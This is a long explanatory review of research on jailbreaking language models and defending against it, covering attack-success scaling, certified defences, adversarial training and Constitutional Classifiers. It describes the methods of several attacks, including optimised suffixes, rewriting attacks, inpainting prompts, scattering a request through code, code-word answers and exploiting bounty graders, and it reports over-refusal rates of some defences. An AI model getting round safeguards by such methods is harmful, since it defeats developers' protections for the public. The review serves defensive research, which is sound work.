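Biroli fitted the trap model on up to 100 alterations per request and used it to predict the unbroken share for up to 10,000. Under the HarmBench judge, its predictions for two Qwen models were off by average factors of 1.04 and 1.07, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 for the Beta distribution. The trap model also did better than the Beta distribution on requests left out of the fit. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the fit used 300 answers for each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict the result of only 10,000. The evidence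 comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from an attack that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The trap model doesn't apply to attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the limited number of test requests. With P requests, the unbroken share is the average of P exponentials, one (1 − θ)^N for each request. At large N, the hardest request accounts for nearly all of the unbroken share, so the curve becomes a single exponential. This happens for any finite test set, whatever distribution the requests came from. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the crossover came later as the subset grew.

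Halder and colleagues used different attacks, so that result doesn't refute their findings. But their comparison is also consistent with Biroli's explanation. A stronger attack raises the success rate of the hardest request in the set, which makes the crossover come earlier even if the wider population has no minimum.

### What data would settle it

The three accounts make different predictions for a very large set of requests:

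| Account | Success rates near zero | Local exponent as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Beta distribution | Settles at α |
| Trap model | Log-normal distribution | Keeps rising, roughly with ln N |
| Polynomial-to-exponential | None below a minimum | Rises in proportion to N, as ν + μN |

A decisive experiment would run the same attack, including the adversarial strings that Halder and colleagues used, on thousands of requests from one source. The minimum would be real if the crossover came at the same N for small and large subsets, but an effect of test-set size if the crossover kept moving to larger N as the subsets grew. The exponent before the crossover would then distinguish the power law from the trap model.

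People would have to check the successes on the hardest requests, because a judge's false positives can also create a minimum. In Biroli's data for the smaller Qwen model, the crossover came at about 100 attempts under the error-prone Granite judge but had not appeared by 10,000 attempts under the stricter HarmBench judge.

The experiment need not be much larger than those already done, because testers can stop working on a request once they have confirmed a success. In the Beta example above, with α = 0.5, testers who allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request would need only about 400 on average. Testing 10,000 requests would take about four million answers, as many as Biroli generated for 400 requests, and about 200 requests would still have no success. Writing 10,000 distinct requests that are all clearly harmful might be harder.

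## Proving a limit on the worst case

Searches, estimates and forecasts can all miss a bad input that nobody has tried. A certificate rules out such inputs within a stated set, usually without checking each one. If an attacker may replace any two tokens of a 20-token request, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are about three trillion versions to check. A proof has to rely on something all these versions share. *Randomised smoothing* adds noise to the input, so that similar requests sometimes turn into the same text. *Domain certification* compares each answer with the predictions of a second model that is not given the request.

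### Averaging a detector over noisy copies

Changing a single token can flip a detector's classification of a request. The detector's average classification over many randomly altered copies of the request is more stable, because two requests that differ in a few tokens can produce identical copies.

Chen and colleagues apply this to safety detectors, which they make by instructing a chat model to label requests as safe or unsafe. As in the randomised defences they attacked, the noise masks or replaces each token with probability β, and another model repairs the copy. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the noise turns request x into copy z, and let f(z) be 1 if the detector flags that copy and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is

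g(x) = Σ p(z | x) × f(z)

and the system blocks a request if its score is at least a threshold τ. The *certified radius* of a harmful request is the largest number of tokens that an attacker can change while the score provably stays at or above τ.

The method comes from image classification, where the noise is a small random number added to each pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this has no direct equivalent for tokens, which are items on a list, not quantities. The proof therefore has to be redone for noise that masks or replaces tokens.

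### The proof as a knapsack problem

The proof uses only one fact about the detector, its score p on the original request x. The task is to find the lowest score that any detector with this property could give to an altered request x′. Chen and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack into a bag:

1. Every possible noisy copy z is an item. Its weight is p(z | x), the probability of getting it from the original request, and its value is p(z | x′), the probability of getting it from the altered one.
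2. The bag holds the copies that the detector flags. Their total weight is p, and their total value is the score of the altered request.
3. The worst possible detector reaches weight p with as little value as it can. It packs the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and takes a fraction of the last one if necessary.
4. The value of the full bag is the lowest possible score for x′.

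Suppose the noise masks each token with a probability of 10% and the attacker changes two tokens. The two requests can produce the same copy only when the noise masks both changed positions, which happens 1% of the time. The other 99% of the original's copies cannot come from the altered request, so the worst possible detector gives them the highest scores first, which adds nothing to the altered request's score. These copies can contribute at most 0.99 to the original's score. If that score is 0.995, the remaining 0.005 has to come from the shared copies, which are equally likely under both requests, so the altered request scores at least 0.005. With three changed tokens, only 0.1% of the copies are shared. The worst detector can then reach 0.995 without them, and the guaranteed minimum for the altered request falls to zero.

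For d changed tokens, the bound under masking is

g(x′) ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

Random replacement needs a longer calculation. At the same p and β, its guarantee is at least as strong in any realistic setting, and almost the same when the vocabulary is large.

A cleverer proof from the same information would not give a tighter limit, because the worst detector in the argument could exist. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the real detector, such as its scores on several reference requests or a limit on how quickly its output can change.

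### How small the certified changes are

Chen and colleagues certified 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each to get a lower confidence bound on p. With random replacement at 10%, the smoothed GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. In a second setting, meant to resemble suffix attacks, they fixed the first ten tokens of each request, added padding at the end, and applied 25% noise to the rest. A Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 substitutions in this setting.

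The white-box attacks on the same kinds of defence used 20-token suffixes, and an attacker language model may rewrite the whole request. The 6.41 figure also counts substitutions within the padded region, so it is not the length of a suffix that an attacker may add. The proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Inserting one word near the start shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison counts nearly the whole text as changed. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead builds its noise from random deletions, which is a more natural starting point for edits that change a text's length.

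More robust detectors would hardly have improved these results. If a detector flagged all million copies, the 99% lower bound on p would be about 0.999995, and the formula for 25% masking would certify at most seven tokens. The measured average in the suffix setting was already 6.57. Certifying 20 tokens with this noise would require a threshold below one in a trillion.

The threshold was already only 0.000046, so the system has to block a request if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues chose this value because the detector flagged none of 100,000 copies of the harmless requests they used for calibration, but that result does not establish the false-alarm rate on other requests. For three of the detectors, raising the threshold to 1% cut the average masking radius from 1.64 tokens to 0.89, and raising it to 10% cut the radius to zero. A low threshold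 also requires more computation. If a request's score is exactly at the threshold, the system needs about 65,000 noisy copies for a 95% chance of seeing even one that the detector flags, so a version that checked only a few copies would not enforce the guarantee.

A much larger radius might not be desirable. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens of each request someone would have to change to remove its harmful meaning, and the average was about three. A detector that still flags the request after those changes is wrong. In one configuration that used GPT-4o to repair the masked text, the average certified radius was 2.76, above the 2.12 that their estimate allows. GPT-4o can guess a missing harmful word from its context. The certificate limits changes in the detector's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct, and does not cover the answers of the chat model behind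 the detector.

### Certificates that assume something about the attack

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that the defence holds with N copies is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

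where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives 99.4%, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%.

The certificate therefore depends on α, which is a property of the attack. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates α by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. For both gradient-based suffixes and the rewriting attack PAIR, success declined exponentially with the number of changed characters instead of dropping to zero. The paper assumes instead only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and takes the values from measured attacks. This is more realistic, but the certificate no longer covers prompts that survive the changes better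 than the measured ones did. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis to smoothing defences in general.

### Domain certification

Smoothing certifies a model's behaviour under small changes to a known request. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt. They consider systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

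They divide all possible texts into a target domain and everything else. Within everything else, the deployer picks out a forbidden set F, leaving aside harmless texts such as gibberish. An *atomic certificate* limits the probability of one particular answer y. A model M has one with bound ε(y) if

M(y | x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x

A *domain certificate* requires the same limit for every forbidden answer:

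M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of this kind, because a prompt with an instruction to repeat a sentence may make the model almost certain to output it. Emde and colleagues therefore add a small *guide model*, G, trained only on text from the target domain. G calculates the probability of an answer without using the prompt. A forbidden answer should be very improbable under G, because G has not been trained to produce anything like it.

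Their method is called VALID. The main model, L, proposes an answer y of N tokens. VALID accepts it if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N

and otherwise asks for another proposal, up to T times. If none passes, the system declines to answer. The threshold k sets how much more probable an answer may be under L than under G, per token. With k = 3, the ratio may be at most 2³ = 8 per token on average.

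The resulting system satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof starts with one round, in which L proposes y with probability L(y | x). If this is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), VALID rejects y, so the probability of returning it is zero. Otherwise, VALID returns y with probability at most L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The limit therefore holds for one round, and over T rounds the probability of returning y is at most T times that limit.

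The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can change the limit. An attacker who makes L more likely to write a forbidden answer eventually pushes the ratio over the threshold, and VALID rejects the answer. An attacker seeking a particular answer does best with a prompt that makes it just improbable enough to pass.

In a hypothetical example, each answer has 20 tokens, k = 3 and T = 1. L gives each token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 in an in-domain answer and 0.01 in an out-of-domain one.

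| | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of L to G per token | 2 | 10 |
| log₂ of the whole ratio | 20 | 66.4 |
| Threshold, k × N | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Bound for any prompt | 2⁶⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸ | 2⁶⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²² |

For the prompt in the example, the probability of returning the out-of-domain answer is exactly zero. The bound of 10⁻²² applies to all other prompts, including any for which the same answer would pass the test.

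### Tests on three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains, training a new guide model for each.

| Domain | Main model | Parameters in the guide | Out-of-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | film reviews, a Bible text and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | the same, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | questions and answers on other subjects |

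With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of the in-domain samples, 95% of the out-of-domain samples in every domain had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. A guide model can be useful even if it generates text poorly. On a toy task of sorting and changing characters, the guide, a small model trained only on the target domain, was right 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the general model.

Stricter guarantees made the medical system less useful. A question from the PubMedQA benchmark counted as correct only if Llama-3-8B chose the right short answer and VALID accepted the reference long answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. These figures are for a single proposal. Allowing five can roughly halve the share of good answers that VALID rejects, while making the bound only five times looser.

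The score fell much more on MMLU-Med, a set of medical and related exam questions. It went from 37.1% at a bound of 1, which every model satisfies, to 14.1% at a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the PubMedQA text on which they trained the guide. The guide had evidently learned a particular kind of medical text, so a deployer would need training examples of every kind of question users ask.

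The bounds also varied widely. For out-of-domain answers that Llama-3-8B wrote itself, the median bound was about 10³³ times smaller than the answer's ordinary probability, but for a tenth of them the bound was at least 10⁸ times larger. Even a bound that loose may restrict an attacker, because attacks can make an answer far more probable than it ordinarily is. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so the "domain certificates" in these tests cover only the answers in a finite test set.

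### What the bound does not promise

The certificate limits the probability of each answer separately, but a model can express the same forbidden content in very many ways. Suppose a prompt gives L ten equally likely choices at each of 24 tokens, and every combination consists of four in-domain tokens followed by 20 out-of-domain ones. As before, G gives each in-domain token a probability of 0.05 and each out-of-domain token 0.01. The log-ratio is then 4 + 66.4 = 70.4, which is below the threshold of 3 × 24 = 72, so VALID accepts every version. Each version has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, within its certified bound of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. But there are 10²⁴ versions, so the system always gives a forbidden answer to this prompt.

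Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds would give a limit on the total probability. They consider the sum intractable because the forbidden set is too large and too hard to define. There is a shortcut for answers of a fixed length N, since the sum is

total probability ≤ 2^(kN) × T × (total probability of forbidden answers under G)

With N = 20, k = 3 and T = 1, this total is below 1 only if G produces forbidden answers of that length less than about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, which is too rare to check by sampling. A threshold that did not grow with length would give a far lower total, but VALID would then reject long on-topic answers, because their ratios also grow with length.

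This affects how a deployer should read ε. Emde and colleagues recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests a second and may return a forbidden response once a year. That ε is right for one particular response, since the system handles about 315 million requests a year. If there were a million forbidden responses, each just within the limit, the certificate would allow the system to return a forbidden response up to 315,000 times a year.

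The bound is also weak for short answers. For a one-token answer with k = 3, it is eight times the answer's probability under G. If "yes" has a probability of one eighth under G, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all. The medical tests focused on answers of at least ten tokens.

Because G ignores the prompt, it cannot detect when a normal in-domain answer is wrong for the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax reports but a terrible one to a question about showers. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would help only if the model kept doing so under attack.

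VALID also restricts the topic of an answer but not the harm it could do within that topic. A guide trained on medical text may give a dangerous dose almost as high a probability as a safe one. Emde and colleagues concede that the guide often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model off a subject but probably cannot align it. This makes it less useful for many of the requests that worry developers most. A chatbot for virologists would need a guide trained on virology, and that guide might give fairly high probabilities to the answers the developer wants to prevent.

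### Later certificates

Later work deals with these objections separately, and each solution gives up part of the original guarantee. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's output satisfies a rule. It searches through possible outputs and checks each one against the rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the outputs found to satisfy the rule, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those found to break it. In a small example with computer commands, three acceptable outputs with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 raise the lower bound to 0.58, while the upper bound stays at 1. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops. The method solves the problem of adding up many wordings, but it requires a rule that a program can check and applies to only one prompt at a time.

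*Lumos* (2025) certifies the probability of a safe answer when the jailbreak is drawn at random. With 50 sampled jailbreaks for each of ten prompts, the median certified range was 57% to 100% for Llama-3.2-3B and 77% to 100% for Qwen3-4B. For three of the prompts, Qwen's probability of a safe answer was at most 21%. These results describe typical jailbreaks from that source, but an attacker would choose the best jailbreak instead of a random one.

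*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the guide with a group of general models. Like VALID, the method builds on an algorithm for preventing copyright violations. It compares the probabilities that the models give to an output, then either returns an output or abstains. Its risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are. All the models receive the prompt, and the guarantee can cover harm as well as topic. However, the safe models must overlap in the answers they would give, or the system will abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining often and shows that its security weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. Suffixes found on one model have also often worked on others, and a jailbreak that worked on every model in the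 group would leave no safe model to match.

The obvious tool for harm within a topic is a judge that reads both the prompt and the answer. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies such judges on a fixed distribution of prompts and answers, which may include jailbreak attempts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) similarly certifies a limit on missed attacks. Neither guarantee holds if the distribution changes, and an attacker who searches for the judge's mistakes changes it. The second paper explicitly excludes such adaptive adversaries. Both guarantees are about an average, so like an accurate estimate of one red team's success rate, they do not limit the worst case.

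All these certificates take the trained model as given. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead considers an attacker who plants examples in the training data. Its method divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. If 70 of 100 models predict one token and 30 predict another, and each planted example can affect only one model, an attacker needs at least 20 examples to produce a tie. Text generation complicates the argument, because changing one token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. The paper therefore develops separate certificates for single tokens, longer sequences and conversations with several turns.

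## Reducing the worst case by training, filters and extra computation

A developer can try to improve a model's worst-case behaviour by changing its weights, filtering its inputs and outputs, or using more computation for each answer. These methods rarely come with a proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is mainly that attacks have failed.

### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training alternates between an inner search for the worst change to a request and an outer step that adjusts the weights so that this change stops working. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write the goal as

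min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a harmful request, y for a harmful answer to it, δ for the attacker's change and Δ for the set of permitted changes. E is the average over the training examples. In their version the loss is

L = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

The search raises the loss L by making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training then lowers L. A model that refused every request would also have a low L, so the developer adds a second term that penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests.

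Every update to the weights can change which inputs are worst, so the search has to run again and again. At the standard 256,000 evaluations per suffix, one pass of token-by-token search over 1,600 requests would take about 410 million evaluations. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper things to change than tokens:

- Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, which suits gradient search, but the altered versions need not correspond to any real text.
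- Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the hidden activations that the model computes from the embeddings.
- MixAT combines changes to tokens with changes to embeddings.

*Circuit breaking* acts on the harmful content rather than the prompt. It retrains the model so that the activations harmful text produces lead to a refusal instead of more harmful text.

Hu and colleagues compared these methods, including their own, DAT, on Llama3-8B using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the ASR of each attack. The "any attack" column also counts repeated sampling of the plain request. The last column shows how often the model complied with prompts from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

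| Training | Gradient suffix | Rewriting (PAIR) | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Circuit breaking | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

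All the forms of adversarial training reduce compliance by about 20 points. Circuit breaking appears not to reduce it, but its training data included XSTest, so its figure isn't comparable with the others.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

The inpainting attack uses a *diffusion language model*, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker chooses a harmful answer and has the diffusion model fill in a prompt that might have come before it. The resulting prompts transfer between models much better than optimised suffixes do.

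Hu and colleagues explain the table by separating two sources of error. Adversarial training searches thoroughly around each request in its training set, but that set covers only a small part of the ways people can phrase a request. A model may therefore resist an optimised string and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. They call such rephrased prompts "data-specific", because models that learn from similar text tend to share these weaknesses.

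Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the diffusion model to write the training prompts. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran the embedding attack on those. Both the generated prompts and the embedding attack were necessary. Without the embedding attack, best-of-N sampling had an ASR of 88% against the trained model. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the inpainting ASR from 54% to 22%. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave a robustness of 78%, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

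DAT's advantage over earlier methods comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. On the other attacks, DAT's highest ASR was 8% and MixAT's was 4%. The test requests differed from the training requests, so the model learned something general about prompts of this type. But none of the five attacks translated requests or changed their tense, and failures on those kinds of prompts were the motivation for DAT.

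Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk on real prompts differs from the risk on generated ones by at most 2Mε, where M limits the size of the loss and ε is the average distance between the real and generated distributions of prompts. Nobody knows ε for real prompts, and the theorem limits an average rather than the worst case.

A model trained to resist one attack can still fail against another that looks almost the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models to resist adversarial strings placed at the end of a text. When the string appeared 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

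Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, are more hopeful about unseen attacks. They hypothesise that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills. They extracted the skills used in attacks from 32 papers published over two years, and compressed them into a small dictionary. They could then describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills. Their training method, ASCoT, uses many different combinations of skills instead of complete known attacks. They report that it substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with few unnecessary refusals.

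They also found that the dictionary explained new attacks better as it covered more skills. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because a larger dictionary would describe almost any text better. The training results are stronger evidence, particularly that covering more skills helped more than simply adding data. Still, a developer cannot train on every combination, because 100 skills can form 161,700 sets of three. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker hides a harmful purpose by combining skills, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

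### What model size and training computation buy

Howe and colleagues studied two families of open models, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the models mostly as classifiers, for example to detect spam, because a wrong label is an unambiguous failure. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, a gradient attack fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

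Adversarial training was much more dependable. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

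Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 2% as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained more than the defender when both doubled their computation. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this continues.

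The slope describes relative growth, and the absolute amounts of computation look better for the defender. In the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on each message succeeded half the time. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to under 10% using a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same amount as attacking ten messages. The defender only had to do this once, so the comparison favours the defender when every message needs its own attack. It is less reassuring for chat assistants, where an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak can reuse it.

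### Constitutional Classifiers

Classifiers can also guard a chat model from outside. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such a list into training data in four steps:

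1. A model trained only to be helpful wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals.
2. Language models and other tools translated and paraphrased these texts and put them into the form of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that had read descriptions of known techniques invented new attacks.
4. The researchers added a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

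One classifier reads the user's input. A second scores the answer after every token and stops generation once the score passes a threshold, so users can still read the answer as the model writes it.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system worked, and after their first submission they learned which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading,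 either by asking a harmless version of the question or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system to block requests about chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On jailbreak attempts that differed from those in its training data, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. These attempts came from a fixed collection, however, and the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not this system.

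### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses of the original design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, such as computer code, for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words, which seem harmless if the classifier checks only the answer. Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker, by varying amounts. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

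Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

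The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computation relative to the first system | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
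| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together allowed 8 such jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the prizes and questions also changed between tests.

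Nobody in the final test, which took about 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. The same had been true of the system with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to treat the final system's result as a measure of how much effort an attack takes, especially given AISI's automated method for breaking the best-defended systems.

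### More computation for each answer

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it check the answer afterwards. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zaremba and others that suggests extra computation at inference time can reliably improve robustness.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a simple check in which the model rereads its answer in a new context, without the user's prompt, and judges whether the answer is harmful. Their layered defence combines this check with two prompt-based measures: a reminder of the model's safety obligations, and Spotlighting, which marks the user's text as data. They ran each defence once on 300 fixed HarmBench prompts, and then against an attacker model that could make ten attempts at each request.

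| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed prompts showed no difference between the reminder and Spotlighting, but Spotlighting was about twice as easy to break. On Qwen, most of the attacker's gain came from the number of attempts. An attacker that never saw the model's replies broke the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled requests, compared with 48 for one that did.

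Checking the answer lowered the ASR more than adding a second prompt-based measure did. In the fixed test on Qwen, the two prompt-based measures together gave an ASR of 18.3%, hardly better than Spotlighting alone, and the check lowered it to 9.7%. The check requires one extra reading of the answer and a one-word verdict. The layered defence raised false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, but the check caused only a minority of the added refusals. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit with fewer false refusals by using the check alone. The check's quality depends on the model's own judgement, which may be why the layered defence held up so much better on Llama.

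An earlier version of the defence protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, to save computation. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Any two-stage filter has this weakness, because the second stage cannot catch what the first lets through. Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers and set the first one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, but a new attack may still score below it.

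### Figures for the newest models

Developers of the largest models now combine these methods. OpenAI credits new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks, and also uses classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure an attacker's success over a stated number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts per request would succeed at least once on about 59% of requests.

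Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards send queries on some risky topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of which are harmless. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed and went to a small group of users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November release.

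The published figures for these models come from very different tests:

- For prompt injection in coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) quotes Fable 5's system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) as giving an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken, the result is excellent. If it is the share of attempts that succeed, and all attempts are equally promising, the attacker would get through in 56% of scenarios.
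- Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls on the models, in over 99% of cases. This figure covers a single known technique.
- In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the three-step tree search had an ASR of 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

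A model can become less safe even as the safeguards around it improve. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the system prompt reduced the problem. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's commentary on the same release, reports that every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, so this older model determined the whole system's worst case in those tests. The safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

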